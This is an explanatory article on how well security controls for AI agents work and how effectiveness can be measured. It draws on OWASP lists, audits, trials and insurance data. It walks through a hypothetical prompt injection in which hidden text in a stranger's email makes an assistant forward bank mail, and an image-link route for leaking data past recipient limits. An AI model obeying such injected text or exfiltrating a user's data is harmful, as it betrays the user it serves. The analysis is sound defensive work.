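# How well do security controls for AI agents work, and how can we tell?

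## What are the controls on an AI agent, and what would it mean for one to work?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or an email account. An agent that misreads a document can delete files or send private emails to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. The companies that build and deploy agents therefore add security controls, meaning any measures meant to lower a security risk, from a filter that scans incoming text to a limit on the files a program may open. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who answered a US government inquiry widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting. Installing an adapted control does not show whether it lowers the risk,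 or by how much.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, builds the model's context (the text the model receives at each step), passes on its tool calls and enforces permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness as having four elements: a loop, a tool interface, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification.

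*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

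The most important step for security is when the harness appends the tool's result to the prompt. A fetched web page or email then sits in the same text as the user's request, and the model processes them together. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text where the agent will read it, so that the agent takes it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which stop a database from running a user's input as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and input. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote it, and David C concludes that prompt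 injection may never be completely fixed. Messages in a Codex prompt are labelled system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority, but Bolin describes a label as a sign of how much weight the text should have, which is a matter of degree.

### An email assistant and a stranger's message

Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox and send mail for them. (Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes nearly the same hypothetical agent, called Email-Bot.) The user asks for a summary of the new mail, which includes an enquiry from a stranger. The enquiry also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to find every message about the user's bank and forward them to an outside address.

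The assistant calls its reading tool, and the harness appends the messages to the context, including the hidden lines. If the model treats those lines as part of its task, it searches the inbox on the next round and sends the mail on the round after that. Then it delivers the summary, and the user may notice nothing. A control can interrupt this sequence at several points.

| Where the control sits | What it acts on | A version for the email assistant |
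|---|---|---|
| Model | How the model treats text already in its context | Training to ignore commands that appear inside mail |
| Input filter | Text on its way into the context | A classifier that scans each message before the model reads it |
| Approval gate | A tool call that the harness has not yet run | The user must confirm each outgoing message |
| Harness permissions | Which tool calls the harness will run at all | The sending tool accepts only addresses on a list |
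| Sandbox | What the agent's processes can reach | The assistant can connect to the mail server and nowhere else |

The training and the classifier are both guardrails, a term for the filters, classifiers, prompts and training methods that developers use to detect or resist harmful inputs or actions. Microsoft (2025) describes one such classifier, Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages. A filter like this can stop the attack by keeping the stranger's message out of the model's context, but if it misses the message, the model reads the hidden lines as if there were no filter. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filtering is also harder because ordinary mail is full of legitimate instructions. A colleague might write "Please forward this to accounts by Friday",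 and a filter strict enough to catch every attack would probably catch that too.

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a model allows it. In Outlook, for example, Microsoft's Copilot drafts the text of an email, but the user must approve the draft and send it. In the example, the message to the outside address would appear on the user's screen, and an attentive user would refuse it. But by then the assistant has already searched and read the private mail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) includes a similar case, an agent that summarises customer records and drafts replies. Approval can limit what that agent sends, but it does not undo the sensitive read or close other permitted routes by which the data could leave.

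A limit on recipients works even if nobody notices the attack. The attacker's address is not on the list, so the call fails even if the hidden lines have completely taken over the model. But the limit also stops the assistant from answering a new customer, and it does not restrict what an email contains. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to "send today's schedule to my boss". The agent fixes the recipient before it opens the calendar, so an injection hidden in a calendar entry cannot redirect the email, but it can still put any text in the body. Similarly, the stranger in the running example could make the assistant send a colleague a phishing link from the user's own address.

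A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. Anthropic describes its own as boundaries fixed in advance, within which the agent works without asking permission at every step. The programmer Willison (2026) highlighted one of Anthropic's examples: if credentials never enter the sandbox, no user, model or attacker can steal them from it. For the email assistant, a sandbox would protect the user's passwords and other files. But it would have to leave the connection to the mail server open, and the stranger's instructions use that connection.

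*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats sandboxes and permissions as separate controls because they fail independently. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still do something destructive that nobody authorised, and no approval policy can contain a process that has escaped its sandbox.

### Controls that judge and controls that enforce

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts the controls around a model into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Its probabilistic examples are classifiers that flag attacks in the model's input, output or internal activations. Its deterministic examples are sandboxing, limits on the file system and rules about which network destinations an agent may contact. Microsoft defines a probabilistic defence as one that makes an attack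 less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, and a deterministic defence as one that guarantees a particular attack will fail, even though the model inside the system remains unpredictable.

Some controls rely on a judgment, while others enforce a fixed rule. The filter on the stranger's message estimates whether the text is an attack, and cleverer wording can change that estimate. The check against the recipient list gives the same answer for an address whatever the email says. An approval gate combines the two, because the harness enforces the wait while a person or a second model makes the decision. A gate can therefore hold every message and still let the wrong ones through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and the Frontier Model Forum treats it as an open question whether gates that users click through create only "the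 illusion of oversight".

Written instructions can look like rules too. A developer might add the line "never forward mail to people outside the company" to the assistant's standing prompt. Gertler and colleagues classify such guidance as context given to the model rather than a permission rule enforced by the harness. The model will probably follow the line, but a good injection may get it to forward the mail anyway. OpenAI says that advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action, should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

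Enforcing controls restrict honest uses of an agent as well as dishonest ones, so there is a drawback to using them everywhere, even though that would be simplest. Meta's proposed Rule of Two, for example, would allow an agent working without supervision to do at most two of three things in one session: read untrusted text, access private data, and communicate with the outside. The theft in the running example requires all three. To follow the rule, the email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, lose its access to the inbox, or write only to trusted recipients. Any of these restrictions would prevent the theft, but each would remove something people want from an email assistant.

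Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would rather build agents that can do less, because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rest on the current class of language models. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on detection alone, but it says deterministic controls by themselves may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, so developers may add probabilistic ones. Its brief also points to designs that enforce finer-grained rules. One of them, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracking where each piece of data came from and applying security policies. For example, the interpreter could apply a stricter rule to an address from a stranger's email than to one the user typed.

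Even a true guarantee covers only what the rule covers. For example, a list of allowed recipients guarantees that the sending tool will not write to an unlisted address, but it does not guarantee that the user's private mail stays private.

### Present, operating, effective

The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a procedure for managing security risk in government systems. In its assessment step, assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". People often don't distinguish between these three claims when they say that an agent "has" a safeguard.

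A control is present if it exists in the system and is switched on. For the email assistant, an inspector could open the settings and see that outgoing mail requires approval. Even this check can mislead, because a control can be present on one path and absent from another. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the sandbox around individual commands does not cover everything that runs in a session. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits. An email assistant might require approval for messages but not for calendar invitations, which can also carry text to an outsider.

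A control operates if it does what its specification describes. The inspector could tell the assistant to write to an unlisted address and confirm that the call fails, or try to send a message without approving it and confirm that the message is not sent. Tests like these usually have a clear pass or fail result.

A control is effective if it reduces harm. NIST defines *control effectiveness* as a measure of whether a control contributes to reducing security or privacy risk. A control can work as designed without doing this. The approval gate may work perfectly while the user approves every message unread, and the filter may catch every phrase in its specification while attackers use other phrases. The recipient list may block every unlisted address while the bank details leave by a different route. Microsoft describes one such route, in which injected text makes the assistant put an image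 link in its summary, with the private data encoded in the link's address. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. The recipient list doesn't apply because no email is sent, and a sandbox around the assistant wouldn't help because the request comes from the user's browser. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes a similar failure in a real product, where a list of permitted network destinations passed its own check and still let a user's files leave.

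The question here is whether a control is effective, which is harder to establish than whether it is present or operating. An inspector can check presence and operation by examining the assistant. Effectiveness can't be checked that way, because it depends on how the harm that occurs with the control on compares with the harm that would have occurred with it off, given the same mail and the same attackers.

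The comparison also has to measure the right outcome. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The filter reduces the likelihood, because the assistant sees the hidden lines less often. The recipient list doesn't make the assistant any less likely to obey those lines, but it limits the damage if it does. A test that counted how often the assistant obeyed them would therefore show no benefit from the list, even if no private messages reached the attacker. For this reason, OpenAI separates an attempted action from a completed impact and recommends checking a control at the boundary where the effect would occur. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attack attempts in a stated test that achieve the attacker's goal, so its meaning depends heavily on how the testers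 defined that goal.

Effectiveness also comes in degrees. A filter might stop half of the attacks or nearly all of them, and it might block one honest message in a thousand or one in ten. An assistant that refused to send any mail would prevent this theft completely but be useless to its owner, so an evaluation needs to measure both the harm prevented and the legitimate work still done. The risk that remains with the control in place is called the residual risk. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model. To follow that advice, the assistant's owner needs at least a rough estimate of how many such thefts would still succeed.

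## What does a list of agent risks tell us about the controls it names?

The owner of the email assistant wants an estimate of how many thefts would still succeed with a control in place, and would probably look first in a threat catalogue, which is a published list of risk categories, usually with suggested controls. Catalogues are useful for learning what can go wrong with an agent, but they contain much less information about how much a given control lowers the risk, mainly because of how people compile them.

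### How the catalogues are made

Three of the best-known catalogues come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that also publishes a long-running list of the ten main risks to web applications.

The most detailed of the three is OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations. It uses a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent with its model, tools, memory and supporting services, to identify threats and suggest controls. It leaves out general threats that other OWASP guides already cover. The guide is meant to help with threat modelling, in which a team works out what it is building, what could go wrong, how to respond, and whether its response was good enough. A generic guide helps a team see what could go wrong and choose a response, but it can't settle whether the response was good enough, because that depends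 on the particular system.

The shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisations contributed to it over more than a year, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. Its categories include hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing tools, and abusing identity and privileges. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco praised the list as a foundation "you can safely anchor your security attention to". A panel of experts can establish that a risk deserves attention without anyone testing an agent with and without the recommended control.

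OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose latest edition came out in August 2026, covers software built on large language models more generally. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the LLM list is for a model that serves as a component inside an application, and the agentic list is for a model that acts, with tools and with memory that lasts between sessions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the new order, which begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs). Each entry describes the risk, some attack scenarios and mitigations.

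MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It organises attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker gets it), and includes case studies and mitigations. An analyst using ATLAS would break the theft from the inbox into a series of techniques, whereas OWASP's lists would place it under one or two risks. Invicti notes that OWASP's 2026 LLM list has an appendix mapping its ten risks to ATLAS and eight other frameworks. The mapping helps readers find where two catalogues discuss the same problem, but it doesn't measure how well any control works.

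### One entry and its control

OWASP's guide discusses a threat called the confused deputy, in which an agent has more privileges than the person it serves and an attacker tricks it into using them. In the guide's example, an agent can run database queries but doesn't properly check the input or the credentials behind a request, so an attacker gets it to run a query that the attacker couldn't run directly. OWASP recommends giving the agent only the access it needs (least privilege) and checking that the user who submits a prompt has permission for the requested action.

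This is sensible advice, but it is hard to tell how much it would help the email assistant. If the assistant follows the hidden instructions in the stranger's message, it acts through the user's account. The user is allowed to read and forward their own mail, so a check on the user's permissions would pass. Least privilege would help more, depending on how the owner interprets it. An assistant that can reach only one mailbox arguably has the least privilege its job allows, and it could still forward everything in that mailbox.

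The entry doesn't say how often the attack succeeds against an agent with broad privileges, or how often it succeeds after someone narrows them. OWASP also warns that even when every tool enforces its own restrictions, an agent can chain tools in unexpected ways that bypass the controls, for example by retrieving sensitive data through one interface and embedding it in a response that the user sees. According to OWASP's discussion, then, the control should help, but attackers can sometimes get around it. An owner would need to test their own system to find out which happens more often.

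### From a listed control to a smaller risk

A category in a list of agent risks shows that an attack is possible. The control listed beside it is plausible, meaning there is some way it would interfere with the attack. How much the control reduces harm, if at all, depends on the system and its attackers.

Suppose a company's email assistants face 1,000 injection attempts a year, and the company is considering a filter that scans incoming mail.

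- **The starting attack rate.** If 20% of attempts would succeed without the filter, there are 200 thefts a year to prevent. If the model already resists all but 0.1% of attempts, there is one, and even a perfect filter could prevent only that one.
- **The share of the category that the control covers.** Take the case with 200 thefts, and suppose that 140 of them start with text in an email and 60 with a false note planted earlier in the assistant's long-term memory. A filter that stops 80% of the first kind and none of the second prevents 112 thefts, a reduction of 56%.
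- **Configuration.** If the administrators switched the filter on for personal mailboxes but forgot the shared ones, which receive half of the attacks by email, it prevents 56 thefts, and the reduction falls to 28%.
- **The attacker's response.** If the attackers notice the filter and all move to the memory route, with the same rate of success, there are 200 thefts again and the reduction is zero.

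The catalogue entry would be the same in every case, correctly naming prompt injection as the risk and filtering as a control.

The second of these facts, coverage, has received some direct study. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and argues that sorting threats by type of attack groups together attacks that need different defences. Its example is the label "adversarial inputs", which is too broad to show where a control belongs. One attack under that label makes tiny, mathematically chosen changes to the numbers that represent a text inside the model, and developers have to deal with it in the model itself. Another plants a document that corrupts the agent's memory, and the defence against it belongs in the software that manages the memory.

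OWASP's categories seem to have the same problem, though "adversarial inputs" isn't one of them. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry for prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as well as injections that persist in memory and affect every later session that reads them. A filter that scans the text of incoming mail is a control for prompt injection, but it could miss both kinds.

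Chu proposes sorting attacks by the layer of the agent they target and by how long they take to have an effect, which gives a grid of 28 cells. Seven cells contain no published defence, and three of those contain documented attacks. These counts are approximate, because one person assigned all the papers to cells, and Chu doesn't claim that any cell count is accurate to better than plus or minus one. The survey also leaves out most of what companies deploy without publishing. But the objection to broad labels doesn't depend on the counts, because one pair of attacks that share a label and need different defences is enough to show that a control can match a category and miss much of what is in it.

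### How far a listing should move a belief

It would be going too far to conclude that a listing is worthless as evidence. Experts chose these controls, and they probably left out many bad ideas. One way to work out how much a listing is worth is to compare how often effective controls get listed with how often ineffective ones do. The ratio of the two is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update a belief:

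odds after seeing the listing = odds before × (chance of a listing if the control is effective ÷ chance of a listing if it is not)

A control is "effective" here if it would at least halve the number of successful attacks on the owner's system at a tolerable cost. Suppose a catalogue would list 90% of effective controls and 80% of plausible but ineffective ones (these numbers are also invented). The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. If an owner initially thought a control had a 50% chance of being effective (odds of 1 to 1), finding it in the catalogue would raise that to about 53% (odds of 1.125 to 1).

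The result depends heavily on the second number, the share of ineffective controls that would be listed anyway, and there is reason to think it is high. Contributors can judge whether a control has a sensible mechanism, but not whether it will fail in a given system because it covers only a fraction of the category or because attackers switch routes. The methods OWASP describes for its lists are expert contributions, review, a vote and, since 2026, incident data. None of these is a trial that would remove a weak control. If the second number is 50% instead of 80%, a listing moves the belief to 64%. If editors listed only controls that had passed a demanding test, and only 10% of ineffective controls could pass it, a listing would move the belief to 90%.

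When several catalogues list the same control, the listings are far from independent, because the compilers read one another's work and map their categories to one another's. Five independent listings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would together raise a probability of 50% to about 64%. Actual listings should raise it less, since the fifth catalogue may include the control only because its editors read the first four.

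With the same invented numbers, a control's absence from a catalogue is more informative than its presence. The catalogue leaves out 10% of effective controls and 20% of ineffective ones, so a control's absence should lower the owner's belief that it works from 50% to about 33%. This inference is weaker if the control may be missing because it is new. A listing is only slight evidence that a control works, so the owner should investigate further.

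### Covering a category and stopping an attack

Developers of guardrails sometimes report how much of a catalogue of risks their product covers, and readers can easily mistake that figure for a level of protection. An example comes from *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a technical report by a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group. The team built guardrail models that flag dangerous-looking user requests and agent responses. To define "dangerous", the team drew up a taxonomy of 185 risk variants and compared it with three OWASP documents.

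| OWASP document | Items the taxonomy covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications (an earlier edition) | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The taxonomy is the same in every row. The share ranges from 47% to 80% because the three documents cover different topics and divide them up differently. The comparison also isn't an independent check, because the team surveyed the same three documents to build the taxonomy.

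An item counts as covered here if the taxonomy has a place for it. The team separately measured how well the models detect the risks, using F1, a score that combines the share of flagged texts that were dangerous with the share of dangerous texts that the model flagged. All four models scored at least 94% on the team's own benchmarks, and the largest scored 91.29% on material adapted from five public ones. These scores measure only how accurately the models label text. To adapt the public material, the team took the attack text out of its original setting, such as the output of a tool, and gave it to the guardrail as a standalone request. No agent ran, so the test could not show whether an attack would have succeeded.

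We can't multiply 60% by 94% and conclude that the guardrail stops 56% of attacks on agents. Attackers don't spread their efforts evenly over the ten items, and an item can count as covered even if the guardrail recognises only some of the attacks that belong to it. F1 also doesn't measure the share of attacks stopped.

### What incident counts can show

The 2026 edition of the LLM list was OWASP's first attempt to check its rankings against recorded incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that earlier editions had too little data for this. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted.

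The final ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to the incident data. The project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgment of so many people. The incident data can still move an entry up or down when it differs widely from the vote.

Misinformation, where a model produces something false and a person or another program acts on it, ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh on the list. Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone.

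OWASP's document credits defenders for the low number of public incidents. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", it says in a passage that appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, and it adds that the public count therefore understates the risk. Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working. Advait Patel, who created a related OWASP tool, made much the same point to ReversingLabs. If they are right, the incident record would be evidence that controls on prompt injection work, and much better evidence than a listing.

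The explanation could be true, but there are others. Attackers may seldom try prompt injection, perhaps because stolen passwords are easier to use. Victims may not notice an attack. The user in the running example, for instance, might never learn that anything had left the inbox. Companies that do notice may not publish what happened. The result also depends on how people sort the records. The theft from the inbox involves prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, and a report that describes only the outcome would omit the injection. Of the 7,714 records, 1,075 (about 14%) had too little detail to sort.

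The number of recorded incidents equals the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that someone detects, publishes and labels correctly. Very different combinations of these three numbers can produce the same count.

| Invented situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences work well | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
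| Few attackers try | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Most thefts go unnoticed | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 100 |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell which situation they are in. They would need to know how many attacks took place and how defended systems fared compared with similar undefended ones.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes the optimistic reading harder to accept. That reading could still be correct if the software around the models is stopping the attacks, but the counts don't show that it is.

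A low count beside a high vote can also reflect a gap in measurement rather than a successful defence. Primeau (2026), writing for the security firm Patrowl about OWASP's list for web applications, notes that supply-chain failures have the fewest occurrences of any category in that list's data. Primeau explains that the count is low because such failures are hard to test for at scale, and that OWASP ranked the category highly anyway because practitioners were worried about it.

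The web list has the advantage of a denominator. CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025* reports that its leading category, broken access control, turned up in 3.73% of the applications tested. This figure measures how common a flaw is, but it doesn't show how well any control works. A raw count of AI incidents has no denominator, so it could double because agents became less safe or because twice as many people were using them.

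High counts are easier to interpret than low ones. If the records are sound, many incidents in a category mean that the harm has happened many times, so the result for misinformation deserves more confidence than any inference from the scarcity of prompt injection. But a high count still depends on what qualifies as an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a public dataset of similar size, includes both attacks on real victims and demonstrations by researchers among its 7,725 entries, though there is no sign that OWASP used it.

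The incident data are also evidence about the risks, not the controls. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Wilson describes the evidence as a way to sharpen "how we prioritize risk". According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders go further in the list itself. Their main advice is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks, and they say they now have evidence to support this. The incidents do support part of the advice, because they show that models with too much agency cause harm, which is a reason to limit them. But a record of failures can't show how much harm a particular limit prevents without information about which of the systems had that limit in place.

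Experts disagree even about this advice. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an agent can make it less secure, because an agent needs considerable freedom to find and fix its own flaws. Most of the other practitioners in the same article favour tighter permissions. Maccherone may well be wrong about most systems, but showing that would require a comparison of restricted and unrestricted agents, which a ranking of risks doesn't include.

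### What the catalogues are good for

OWASP's lists are meant to help developers and security teams decide what to work on, and they have advantages for that purpose.

A list of agent risks gives teams a shared vocabulary. Two teams can compare how well they stop tool misuse only if they mean the same thing by it. Common labels also let researchers combine evidence from different places. The *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* site tags each entry with OWASP and ATLAS categories, so a researcher can pull out every incident tagged as prompt injection and look for patterns. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established security frameworks. A company can use it to see which of its existing controls are relevant to an agent before buying new ones.

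Catalogues also help people notice risks they have missed. The owner of the email assistant might have thought hard about injected text but never considered the assistant's long-term memory, or the bill if an attacker sets it to work on an endless task. In its comparison, *SingGuard-NSFA* explains that the items it doesn't cover are ones a guardrail can't detect from a single message, including failures that spread between agents, weaknesses in the supply chain and the lack of a sandbox. This list is more useful to a buyer than the 60% coverage figure because it shows which other controls to look for.

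The same quality makes a catalogue a good basis for a test plan. A tester checking a list of allowed recipients could easily miss the image link that leaks data through the user's browser. The 2026 LLM list covers this leak under improper output handling, which, as Invicti explains, now includes programs that automatically fetch whatever a model's output links to. That entry has dropped from fifth place to tenth, so a team that tested only for the top few risks would miss the leak. For planning tests, the descriptions are therefore more useful than the ranks.

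The case for relying on a catalogue is strongest when the control it recommends removes a capability. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, for excessive agency, OWASP advises developers to minimise the number of tools an agent has, what each tool can do and what permissions it carries. If the owner follows this advice and removes the assistant's sending tool, no wording in a stranger's email can make the assistant use that tool, and the owner doesn't need to run many trial attacks to establish this. The owner can be confident because of how the control works, not because it is on a list, although the list may have given them the idea.

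This reasoning applies only to the capability the owner removed. An assistant without a sending tool may still create calendar invitations or write a summary with an image link, and the warning about chained tools in OWASP's guide applies to both. The owner can be sure that one route is closed, but the number of thefts this prevents depends on how many attackers would have used that route and how many of them will find another.

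## How do other parts of cybersecurity find out whether a control works?

Companies had to judge whether passwords, software updates and staff training worked long before they had AI agents. They could find controls to adopt in published standards, but Woods and Seymour note in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) that no authority collects the evidence and ranks controls by how well they work. Somewhat more evidence is now available. Laws that make companies disclose breaches have given researchers data to study, insurers have begun to compare claims with their customers' security, and a few organisations have run randomised trials. But the evidence that companies most often show their customers is an audit, which checks whether a company has adopted and follows a set of controls, not whether those controls reduce breaches.

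### What a passed audit establishes

A company that buys an online service often asks the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines the seller's controls. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether the seller described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a stated period. The accounting firm Keiter gives an example of a badly designed control in *What you need to know about the auditor opinion*. An employee runs a query to list everyone with access to a system so that someone can review the list, but the query mistakenly leaves out vendors. Even if staff carry out the review exactly as designed, they will never catch a vendor who shouldn't have access.

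The extra part of a Type 2 examination tests what auditors call "operating effectiveness", but this shows only that a control operated, not that it reduced harm. The auditor judges the controls against the seller's own promises. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), the opinion concerns whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company achieved its "service commitments and system requirements". Reports also differ in scope. Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers twelve months and five subjects, including privacy and availability, while QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers three months and security alone.

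Suppose the maker of the email assistant hires an auditor, who picks 40 outgoing messages from the year's logs and finds a user's approval for each one. The logs don't show whether the user read the messages, and nobody has looked at what would have happened without the approval gate, so the audit can't be used to estimate how much harm the gate prevented. An audit is still useful evidence of whether a control is configured correctly. In the earlier example, where a company forgot to switch on its filter for shared mailboxes, an auditor who sampled those mailboxes would have found the mistake.

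Audit frameworks for AI are more specific but have the same limit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which contains 247 control objectives and comes with a 320-question questionnaire (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A company can submit its own answers to a public registry or go further and have an outside auditor certify it. For a filter on incoming text, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) directs the auditor to verify that the company has documented its process, covers threats such as multilingual attacks, regularly has people attack the filter, fixes what they find, and reviews how well the filter works.

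A company that does all this probably has a better filter than one that doesn't. But the steps set no attack success rate that the filter must achieve, and they don't require a comparison with the filter switched off. A filter that stops 30% of attacks and one that stops 95% could both pass. (Other schemes, such as NIST's assessment methods and the Common Criteria for certifying products, vary how deeply the assessor looks.)

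### A randomised trial of phishing training

Staff training is easy to audit, because the personnel system records who completed it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) examines whether phishing training works by analysing an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950, and each employee received a fake phishing email once a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, with a different style of training for each group. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

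On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. After adjusting for the particular email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, the researchers estimated that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0% to 13.7%. So the training probably helped a little. The wording of the email mattered far more, as these five of the ten emails show.

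| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.62% | 1.52% to 2.41% |
| Problem with login account | 3.44% | 0.97% to 1.27% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25% to 9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37% to 20.07% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85% to 31.99% |

A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August could see clicks fall by about 95% without training anyone. Ho and colleagues suggest that mistaking this kind of drop for an effect of training may explain why some earlier studies, which followed a workforce over time without an untrained group, found large benefits. Laboratory studies may also have found large benefits because volunteers pay attention. Participants in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training, whereas more than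 half of the training sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the training, including traits that nobody measured. This is true only of the groups as assigned. Employees who finished an interactive training session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who started one and didn't finish, but they had chosen to finish and may have been more careful to begin with, which would be a selection effect. The researchers argue that selection can't be the whole explanation, because employees who finished a non-interactive page showed no such benefit. This is suggestive, but finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, which may have selected for more careful people than scrolling to a button did.

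The trial took place at only one organisation and counted clicks rather than stolen passwords or breaches. Every group received the fake emails, so the trial measured the effect of the training page but not of the phishing exercises themselves.

Ho and colleagues had a good reason to count clicks, which is that clicks are common. A standard approximation gives the number of subjects needed in each of two groups for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference:

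n ≈ 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the bad outcome without and with the control. A trial needs about 2,100 people per group to detect a fall in clicks from 50% to 45%. Actual losses are much rarer, and Woods and Seymour cite a claims frequency of 0.12% among customers of the insurer At-Bay. A trial would need about 52,000 companies per group to detect a control that halved this rate.

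### Insurance claims

Insurers and brokers can study real losses without running a trial. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the broker's analysts matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and reported incidents, ending in November 2021. They gave each control a score:

signal strength = share of companies without the control that had a claim ÷ share of companies with the control that had a claim

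Hardening, which here means using software to enforce secure settings across a company's machines, had by far the highest score, at 5.58. Running phishing exercises at least once a year scored 1.76. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, scored only 0.85 on the question about administrators' accounts. Taken literally, that score means companies with MFA on those accounts had more claims than companies without it.

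One reason not to take such scores literally is that 96% of the companies already had hardening, so its score depends heavily on the few that did not. For example, if 960 of 1,000 companies had the control and 9 of them made a claim, while 2 of the other 40 did, the score would be 5.3. If only one of those 40 had made a claim, it would be 2.7.

A larger problem is confounding, where something else about a company affects both its controls and its losses. This may explain an odd pattern in Marsh McLennan's results, where fixing "high" severity flaws within a week scored 2.19 but fixing the more dangerous "critical" ones within a week scored only 1.57. Only 24% of companies aimed to fix high-severity flaws that fast, and those companies were probably unusually well run in other ways. Confounding can also make a good control look useless. Woods and Seymour point out that financial firms suffer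 many attacks despite investing in the best controls, because criminals target them more.

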